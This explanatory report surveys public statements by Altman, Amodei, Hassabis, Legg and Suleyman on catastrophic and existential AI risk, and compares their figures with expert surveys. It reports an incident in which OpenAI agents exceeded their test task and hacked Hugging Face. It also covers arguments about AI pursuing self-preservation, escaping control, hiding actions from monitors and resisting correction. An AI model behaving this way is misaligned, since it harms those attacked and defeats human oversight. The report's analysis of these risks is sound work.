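# What frontier AI lab leaders have publicly said about catastrophic and existential AI risk

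## Who are the five leaders, and what did they say about AI risk before 2025?

Several people who run leading artificial intelligence companies have said publicly that the technology they are building could kill a great many people or end humanity. They include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later moved to Microsoft. Their organisations are frontier labs, which are companies or divisions of companies that build the most capable general AI models.

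The warnings cover both catastrophic and existential risk. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths or the collapse of vital systems, from which humanity could still recover. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Speakers often switch between the two without saying so. The informal term p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster, blurs the distinction further because each speaker decides what counts as disaster.

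Altman ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. He co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015 and is its chief executive. Amodei worked at Google Brain and then became OpenAI's vice president of research. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 there. He left in 2020 to co-found Anthropic, which he leads.

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but Journal of Petroleum Technology's *DeepMind and Google* defines it as a hypothetical program that matches or beats a human at intellectual tasks. Hassabis is chief executive of Google DeepMind and Legg is its chief AGI scientist. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him, Suleyman left DeepMind in 2019 for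 a policy job at Google and co-founded the chatbot company Inflection AI in 2022. He was at Microsoft by the time Bloomberg (2025) interviewed him.

### 2011: Legg's range and Amodei's doubts

Legg was the first of the five to give a number. In 2011 Alexander Kruel began emailing AI experts questions about the risks, and Legg, whose doctoral thesis was called *Machine Super Intelligence*, replied. His answer, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", makes little sense without the question.

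Kruel had asked for a conditional probability, the chance of "negative consequences" given "badly done AI". In a note, he defined "negative" as human extinction and "extremely negative" as humans suffering. He set no time limit, and Legg objected that the answer depended on one. Legg thought humanity would probably die out eventually, with technology playing some part, but that extinction within a million years was very different from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. His range was for extinction within that single year, and he added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

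Read strictly, Legg's estimate covers only extinction within the first year, and only if AI is badly done, so it is not the overall chance that AI kills everyone. If, for illustration, AI had an even chance of being badly done and well-made AI posed no danger, his range would shrink to between 2.5% and 25%, and it would still leave out extinction after the first year. Legg may also have answered without Kruel's condition that AI is badly done, because he restated the time span but not the condition. The top of his range is ten times the bottom, which is better evidence of his uncertainty than of any particular level of risk.

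Elsewhere in the exchange, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, assuming no global catastrophe happened first. He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than people across nearly all intellectual tasks) that set out to eliminate people would do so efficiently. He also thought companies or governments might start an arms race if they began to panic in secret. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, which covers 37 of the experts Kruel interviewed, found that most respondents thought it implausible that human-level AI would cause human extinction.

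Amodei was among the doubters that year, though he questioned how people framed the risk. In a conversation recorded by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), another speaker compared work on AI risk to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that the comparison assumed people understood the situation more concretely than they did. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what people expected. He also found the terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI, then used at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened.

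### 2015: Altman's posts and DeepMind's reassurances

DeepMind founders Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), in *General Purpose Learning Machines*, called safety and ethics an important topic that everyone should take very seriously. They also rejected the idea that human-level AI was just around the corner, and partly blamed Hollywood for the doomsday images in the press. They thought the hard technical problems still ahead would give researchers time to come to grips with the safety questions, so their reassurance depended on slow progress.

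Altman published two posts titled "Machine intelligence" on his personal blog before OpenAI existed. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

Altman argued that an AI system could wipe out humans through indifference, while pursuing some other goal. He compared this to people killing bacteria when they wash their hands, without any ill will. Most goals could make use of resources that people are using now, and some, such as self-preservation, could be easier to reach with no people around. He expected that someone would eventually give a program the goal of surviving and reproducing, and that even if nobody did, survival would probably emerge as a useful subgoal. Developers typically give a learning program a fitness function to optimise, and Altman recalled from his student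 days in Stanford's AI lab that programs often do this in ways nobody predicted. The usual name for the underlying problem is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

Altman partly admitted the gaps in this argument. A system with a dangerous goal still needs the means to act on it, and he thought machines that could build killer robots without human help were probably some way off. But he argued that software able to improve itself might advance slowly and then suddenly "go vertical", so nobody could say with confidence whether the danger was ten years away or a hundred. He gave no probability for any step in the argument.

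He thought an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate was more certain to happen than a machine catastrophe. But the virus was unlikely to kill everyone, whereas superhuman AI could. He added that people already feared most of the other big threats. So he called AI the "greatest threat" because of how complete the harm could be, not because he thought it was the most probable disaster. Legg's 2011 list had the same two risks at the top.

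In the second post Altman asked governments to regulate, and suggested that the United States would need a new agency to do it. He wanted rules for two cases. One was misuse, harm done by people using AI, for which his examples were attacks on financial markets and air traffic control. The other was an accident in which the system itself behaved unpredictably. His proposals were fairly specific:

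- Regulators would watch for groups that were training such a system or getting significant help from one, and companies would periodically show them what their systems could do.
- Past a certain checkpoint, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, submit parts of their code to outside review, and have a person approve each round of self-improvement.
- The first superhuman system would have to do no harm to humanity, directly or indirectly. It would detect rival systems without acting against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world.
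- Governments would fund groups that complied, especially for safety research, and would start on a longer-term plan for living alongside such machines.

Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement the rules for the first system, and he doubted that the development safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors. He thanked Amodei in particular for reading drafts ("especially Dario"), so the future heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing the subject before either company existed.

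Altman made a better-known remark in June of that year, when Mike Curtis, Airbnb's vice president of engineering, interviewed him on stage at the company's Open Air conference. The conversation ranged from an investment bubble to coal plants (Business Insider, 2015). Altman said that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world," but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark sounds like a joke, and he gave no date or mechanism, but he treated the subject seriously in the rest of the interview. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, noted that Altman said he would spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety research if he were President Obama, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such work.

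Suleyman said in a 2015 talk that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". Business Insider's *Google* has the fuller passage, in which he likened AI to washing machines and tractors, tools whose capabilities people limit. He presented this as "our perspective" at DeepMind, although his co-founder Legg had named AI the century's top existential risk four years earlier.

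### May 2023: a Senate hearing and a one-sentence statement

By 2023 ChatGPT had made Altman famous, and on 16 May he testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman his 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, said job losses were his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman what his was.

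In his reply, recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman talked about employment. He expected a significant impact that was hard to predict, thought the jobs of the future would be better, and urged senators to think of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature". The post had nothing to do with jobs, but he did not correct the senator for reading it that way. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was.

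When Blumenthal pressed him, Altman said his worst fears were that the field, the technology and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways and was part of the reason for starting the company, adding that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." The answer is compatible with his 2015 posts, but it did not reveal that he had once written about extinction. Altman was more concrete when Senator Josh Hawley asked about elections, and called the models' ability to manipulate and persuade one of his areas of greatest concern.

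His policy views were closer to his earlier ones. He suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities". He also wanted safety requirements for the most powerful models and some form of global coordination. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported his call for a US or global agency. Licensing went further than the 2015 proposal that companies periodically show regulators their progress, because a regulator can refuse a licence. His opening statement did not include the detailed engineering rules of 2015, such as human approval for each round of self-improvement.

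Two weeks later, on 30 May 2023, Altman's signature appeared on a statement that used the word he had avoided, "extinction". The 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The official list of signatories includes all five leaders: Altman, Amodei and Hassabis as chief executives of their companies, Legg as chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, and Suleyman as chief executive of Inflection AI. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that staff confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and that no leaders from Meta had signed.

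Signing the statement marked a change of emphasis for Hassabis. In 2015 he had put his name to the view that reality was less extreme than the doomsday images, and in 2023 he endorsed treating extinction as a subject for governments. The two positions are compatible, because the one-sentence statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about. People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it sincerely. The organisers kept it short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks.

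### Amodei's two estimates

Later that year, on 10 July, the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei about existential risk at *Fortune* magazine's Brainstorm Tech conference in Utah. Amodei said that bias and misinformation were already present. In "a couple years", as models improved at science and engineering, people would be able to use them to do very bad things that they could not do otherwise. In the longer term, he worried about systems that act in the world as well as producing text, which might become too autonomous for anyone to stop or control. He put existential risk at the extreme end of this loss of control. He advised the audience not to "freak out" about it, since it would not happen tomorrow.

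Kahn then asked Amodei whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. Oreskovic (2023) reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* that Amodei said he expected a very good outcome, but put the risk "that this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%". He didn't say what going wrong meant, and his earlier answer had ranged from biased chatbots to human extinction, so the phrase could cover many different outcomes.

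He was more exact on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show* on 6 October, where he gave a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* quoted the same words that month. NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) reported them as a one-in-four chance of "wiping out humanity", which uses only the top of the range and an outcome Amodei had not named. His estimate covers both catastrophes that civilisation could recover from and existential ones, without giving separate odds for each.

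In the same interview, Amodei gave a 75 to 90% chance that the technology arrives and "everything goes fine". This range is 100% minus his 10 to 25% estimate for a civilisation-wide disaster, so it leaves no room for a future that is bad but less severe. He was probably thinking in round numbers about two broad outcomes rather than ruling out anything in between. The October range has a higher top than his July estimate, but this is only weak evidence that he had grown more worried, because the two estimates were for different outcomes. He was still near the top of that range two years later, when Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

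### Suleyman: contain the technology, stop talking about superintelligence

Suleyman published *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar, in September 2023. Its central problem is containment, meaning how states can keep control of very powerful technologies as they spread. According to the headline of Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), he considers containing AI both imperative and nearly impossible.

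In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the main threat is the proliferation of power. If companies keep releasing each new generation of frontier models for anyone to download and modify, small groups and even individuals could gain abilities that only states have now. For instance, an AI system could coach someone through making a pathogen, including where to buy equipment and how to fix problems in the lab. He was talking about models several generations ahead, and he thought Meta's freely available Llama 2 had not materially raised the risk of catastrophe. He thought the danger of concentrated power, namely authoritarian misuse, was equally bad.

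That month he also told *MIT Technology Review* that "the existential-risk stuff has been a completely bonkers distraction". He said there were "like 101 more practical issues", including privacy, bias and facial recognition. Confino (2023) reported the remark in *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*. Suleyman made it less than four months after signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

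These statements conflict less than they appear to, because he was dismissing a particular scenario, in which a model becomes dangerous simply because developers train it at large scale, then escapes, deceives people and rewrites its own goals. He saw no evidence that developers were on that path and set the question aside for about a decade. Part of his complaint was that talking about the risk had been counterproductive, which he could believe while still thinking the risk was real. In his experience, talk of superintelligence had put officials off, whereas national security staff listened when he described misuse by hostile groups.

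The rest of the conflict between Suleyman's statements is harder to resolve. He told 80,000 Hours that he gave "a nontrivial percentage to some kind of existential threat over a decade", and said he took it very seriously. He named two capabilities that would bring the danger closer: autonomy, where a system sets its own goals and acts without oversight, and recursive self-improvement, where it updates its own code and retrains itself. He said Inflection was working on neither. In the same Confino article that quoted his "bonkers" remark, he proposed that self-improvement should perhaps be a licensed activity, like handling anthrax or nuclear materials. He would have had little reason to propose this if he were sure the existential threat was a fantasy. His statements are easiest to reconcile if his view was about timing and priorities, and "bonkers" was an overstatement.

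Only Altman's warnings predate his company. He had no AI lab to promote when he wrote that superhuman machines might kill everyone, which bears on the later dispute over whether commercial motives explain such warnings. Legg had already co-founded DeepMind when he answered Kruel. Only Legg and Amodei attached percentages to their warnings. Legg was estimating the chance of extinction within one year of human-level AI and Amodei the chance of a much more loosely defined failure, so comparing their figures can't show whether concern rose or fell.

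## What have they said since 2025, and what has changed?

By autumn 2026, the leaders were arguing less about whether AI could cause a catastrophe and more about how fast companies should build it. Amodei and Altman changed their positions the most. Both asked for limits on AI progress and cited an incident that summer in which AI agents attacked another company.

### Amodei: from limited rules to a slower pace

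When Axios asked Amodei for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said "I really hate that term". He then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". As in 2023, his two figures add up to 100%. Axios defined p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei did not name that outcome.

Amodei (2026) set out the risks at length that January in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He focused on "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, and its owners could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it might be only one or two years away, or considerably further off.

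Quartz listed the dangers Amodei described: autonomous AI, misuse by individuals (particularly in biology), misuse by states (especially authoritarian ones) and economic disruption. At Davos that month, in a conversation the World Economic Forum transcribed, he added that the dangers nobody has thought of yet might be the hardest to deal with.

In the essay, he also rejected "doomerism", by which he meant the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. In his view, some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 and had called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. A backlash followed, and politicians turned to AI's opportunities just as, he wrote, the world was getting "considerably closer to real danger". He also wrote that he did not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", though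 he had given a percentage four months earlier.

In January, Amodei wanted limited rules and thought much stronger action would need better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By June he was asking for stronger rules, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted compulsory tests for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

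In September, Amodei decided that testing was not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since about the summer and could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems. The other was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went beyond their task in a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

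The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could have done far more. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one, although he expected the possible damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails. The warning includes a date range, a mechanism and a cost, which makes it much more specific than his 25% figure. It would still be hard to prove wrong, because he said only that a swarm could do this, not that one would.

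He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier AI company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
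- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone complies.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believed an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

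This was a change from January. At Davos that month, the moderator suggested that he could "just slow down", and he answered that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He proposed ending sales of advanced chips to China, which would leave companies like his and Hassabis's to settle the pace between themselves.

In November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large and he believes safe development is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. But he now proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement and the overall pace of the frontier.

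Amodei also slowed his company slightly. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Both delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei had said would make a large difference.

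### Do the "grim cosmic dice" fit with a 25% risk?

In Part 2, Amodei objected to the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and that the right choices can make it "very small". If so, it's unclear what his 25% estimate was measuring.

The two views are compatible if the 25% was partly a forecast of what people will choose. Suppose, for illustration, that careful development carries a 2% chance of a very bad outcome, careless development carries a 48% chance, and developers are equally likely to be careful or careless. The overall chance is then (0.5 × 2%) + (0.5 × 48%) = 25%, but the actual risk is either 2% or 48%, depending on how developers behave.

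Anyone who holds both views must expect a good deal of careless development. If careful development carries a 2% risk, an overall risk of 25% requires a 23% chance of careless development if carelessness always ends badly, and a higher chance if it doesn't. Amodei gave Axios no such breakdown. He also gave his figure a year before he proposed pacing, so we can't infer from it how much he thinks his plan would help.

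### Altman: two ways to fail

Altman mixed his warnings with more reassurance. In an interview at a G20 innovation summit on 2 September 2026 (Allen, 2026, *Axios interview*), he said that models were becoming superhuman in many capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He suspected that progress on alignment and safety would set OpenAI's pace from then on. But he also said "I don't want to go too doomer here" and that AI had so far gone better than people expected. He called his camp "the pragmatic centrists".

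He was more specific in a post on X on 14 September, reported in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026). He wrote that AI progress could go "very badly" if people lost control of AI, or if AI concentrated enormous power in one person, company or country, which might then impose its worldview on everyone else. He thought that avoiding both meant finding a "narrow middle path".

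It is hard to avoid both loss of control and concentration of power because reducing one risk can increase the other. If only a few closely watched organisations may build the strongest systems, governments can more easily prevent loss of control, but those organisations gain power. Spreading the technology widely limits their power but makes loss of control harder to prevent. OpenAI is one of the companies that could end up with too much power, and Altman said at the summit that it did not want to be the only one.

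Both dangers differ from the one Altman described in 2015, when he wrote that a machine might wipe people out through indifference. They could still count as existential risks if they were permanent, even if everyone survived. Altman did not say whether he thought they would be permanent, and he gave no probability for either.

The next day, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, an evidence-based argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it follows human intent. Including training matters because a company that checks a model only before release may already have a dangerous system running inside its own network. The Hugging Face attack, for example, took place during testing.

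Altman did not always give the incident the same weight. On 2 September he said he was cautious because of rapid progress and superhuman capabilities, not because of one event that "people can project all sorts of things onto". Two weeks later, Fortune reported that he described it as OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. He may have meant that the incident drew attention to a danger he already had other reasons to believe in. Amodei relied on it more heavily, giving it as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

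On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they presented human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to restrict it. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. In 2015, Altman had similarly proposed stricter rules for developers past a certain checkpoint.

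Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. They also wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity does not measure this, since two models could predict text equally well while one was much better at hiding its actions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the post left out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

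Altman and Amodei also seem to disagree about what people should keep control of. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cites remarks in which Amodei favoured handing some decisions to AI once it is better at them, including "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they decided worse. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that he had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Altman said that month that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". A society that chose to hand decisions to AI and could take them back would not have lost control in the sense both men fear, but it is less clear whether people could still take them back after depending on AI for a generation.

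### Hassabis: "non-zero", and solvable given time

Hassabis told an Axios summit in December 2025 that the risk of disaster was "non-zero". He gave no percentage. That July, he had said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a figure would imply more precision than anyone has. Legg raised a similar objection in 2011 but still gave a range. "Non-zero" is safer than a percentage and less informative to the public, because it covers both a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-two chance.

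At Davos he said more about what the risk depends on. He said that bad actors could use AI for harm, and that developers racing one another could build systems that are not technically safe. He called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space". He was sure the best minds would solve it if they worked together, but he thought rival projects might prevent that by splitting the effort. Like Amodei, then, he thinks the danger depends on how people develop AI.

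By January 2026 Hassabis no longer assumed, as he had in 2015, that researchers would have time to deal with safety. He still estimated a 50% chance that a system would have all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade. Even with a longer timeline than Amodei's, he said a "slightly slower pace" might be good so that society could get the transition right. He also wanted countries to agree on minimum safety standards for deploying AI. In July 2026 he called for urgent action.

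At Davos he also described worries unrelated to catastrophe. He said he was kept up at night by the question of where people would find meaning and purpose if AI did most of their work, which he thought might be a harder problem than distributing the wealth.

### Legg: severe harm without a number

Legg has said the least of the five. His main statement is an April 2025 technical paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which he wrote with Rohin Shah and other colleagues at Google DeepMind. It deals with severe harm, meaning harm large enough to significantly damage humanity as a whole. That includes extinction but could also include lesser disasters, so the paper covers a much wider set of outcomes than the extinction estimate he gave in 2011.

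Legg and his co-authors divide the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise when many people and systems interact and no single one is at fault. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, where they think technical work by developers can help most. They give no probability of severe harm but consider it plausible that developers will build very powerful AI by 2030.

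### Suleyman: superintelligence on conditions

In 2023 Suleyman had set superintelligence aside for about a decade, but by November 2025 he was leading a superintelligence team at Microsoft. He called the goal "Humanist Superintelligence", an AI "subservient to humans" that would keep people "at the top of the food chain", according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*. He described himself and his colleagues as "accelerationists" who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible within constraints. In December he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not keep developing a system that could "run away from us".

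His position on recursive self-improvement has shifted more than once. In 2023 he said his company was not working on it and suggested that governments might license it. In November 2025 he told Axios that Microsoft was pursuing it "and we should", because it would bring performance gains. A year later he was calling AI that improves AI a dangerous capability (Abhijith M B, 2026, *Really, really nervous*). Thinking a capability is dangerous is consistent with thinking it is worth developing, but his 2023 suggestion of a licence implied that companies should not decide alone whether to develop it.

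In September 2026 he told Fortune that "now's the time" for the leading labs to coordinate on safety. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reported that this would include the labs telling third parties how capable the labs' models are. That month he also began a public dispute with Anthropic in an essay called "A warning about 'model welfare'". He wrote that trying to develop conscious AI would be "catastrophic" for humanity, according to CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*. He also warned that AI could become a rival to humans, according to Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026).

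Suleyman objects to the way Anthropic trains Claude, which he says could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). At a Fortune conference on 7 December, he said a model that first asks how it feels about a situation would be "much, much more difficult" to control (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*). The document Anthropic uses to train Claude speculates about whether the model might deserve compensation or need to consent to its role. Anthropic has also let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, which it describes as exploratory work on AI welfare for rare, extreme cases.

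Suleyman claims that AI cannot suffer, because suffering needs a biological pain network, and that a model with a sense of its own interests will be harder to control. The second claim could be true whether or not the first is, since a model could resist correction without feeling anything. Researchers could also test the second claim by checking whether models trained to have a sense of their own interests accept correction less often than others.

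On 30 November he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it" (quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026). International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) reported the remark as a call for companies to stop developing models they cannot align or control. The rule is strict, but it has little force unless there is a test for alignment and someone other than the model's developer applies it.

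At the Fortune conference a week later, he called safety, alignment and containment "the only thing that matters". He added that Microsoft was deliberately staying two or three months behind the frontier because being at the front costs so much. Some of that gap may not be deliberate, since he expected the superintelligence team to need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models when he launched it in November 2025.

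Amodei's 25% is the only percentage in the table below, and it is older than his latest statement.

| Leader | Latest statement | Number, if any | Outcome named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Essay proposing laws to pace AI, November 2026 | 25% (September 2025) | Things go "really, really badly"; his essays name loss of control and misuse |
| Altman | Post with Brockman on limits to superintelligence, 30 November 2026 | None | People lose control of the future; in September, also concentrated power |
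| Hassabis | Call for urgent action, July 2026 | None; "non-zero" (December 2025) | Misuse, and unsafe systems from a race (Davos, January 2026) |
| Legg | Co-written safety paper, April 2025 | None | Severe harm to humanity, including extinction |
| Suleyman | Fortune conference, 7 December 2026 | None | AI that people cannot control |

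## How do the leaders' figures compare with what surveyed researchers answer?

Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. That is well above the chance a typical AI researcher gives for AI causing human extinction or something similar, but he was answering a different question. Depending on what he meant, he could be more worried than most experts or less.

### What experts said in 2026

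The newest estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote out their reasons.

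*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive. The answers depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and at 10% if AI can by then match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Amodei expects fast progress, so 10% is the fairer figure to compare with his.

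The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. If Amodei's 25% covered every event at least that large, he would be less worried than most of the experts.

The experts also gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. If one person gave both median answers, that person's chance of such an event by 2035 would be about 31% (0.62 × 0.5). In his warning that September about a swarm of AI agents, Amodei gave a much earlier date, 6 to 12 months away, but no probability, so he and the experts don't contradict each other.

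### What researchers said about extinction in 2023

The LEAP questions were about mass deaths. The most useful survey on extinction is an older one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had published the year before in any of six leading AI venues. They offered each person $50 and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate.

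The survey randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It also asked everyone about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
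| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same outcome, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| High-level machine intelligence, if it exists, has extremely bad effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

If Amodei's 25% were for extinction or disempowerment, it would be higher than the answers of at least three-quarters of the researchers who estimated the risk from future AI advances with no time limit. Their median answer was 5%, and the middle half of their answers covered 19 percentage points, so the top of that range can't be above 24%. On the question about high-level machine intelligence, only about one in ten gave 25% or more.

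The results also contain a contradiction. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the researchers had assigned them at random and had found the same gap in 2022. The more specific wording probably raised the estimates, perhaps because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

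AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. At the end of October 2025, Grace's *FAQ*, a post defending the survey's methods, still listed the results as "coming soon". Grace also compared the 2023 survey with one that O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) published in 2025. The UCL survey had 53% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%. Grace runs the competing survey and so isn't neutral, but with a response rate that low, the people who answered could differ more from those who didn't.

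### Do people in industry give different answers?

The leaders all work in industry, so it would help to know whether industry researchers are more worried than academics, but none of these surveys establishes this. Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% for extinction in both groups, but did not report how many people were in each. Industry researchers were also less likely to take part. In the journal version of the paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues estimated that people from industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

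In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) compared the views of academics, industry professionals and AI safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), but were not asked for a probability of doom. Average agreement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated was 3.57 among industry professionals, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers.

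So the industry group was slightly more sceptical about catastrophic risk than the academics. But it made up 16.3% of the sample, at most 18 people, and judging by the published averages, only 14 of them seem to have answered. With a group that small, a gap of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance.

Field found a clearer division between respondents who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Those who saw it as a tool were more likely to call the risks overstated, and they knew less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or only heard of it. This is the idea behind Altman's 2015 argument that survival would emerge as a useful subgoal. Learning about such ideas may make people more worried, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to read about them.

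Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) also found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Those forecasts were about AI progress, however, and people who agree on how capable AI will become can still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

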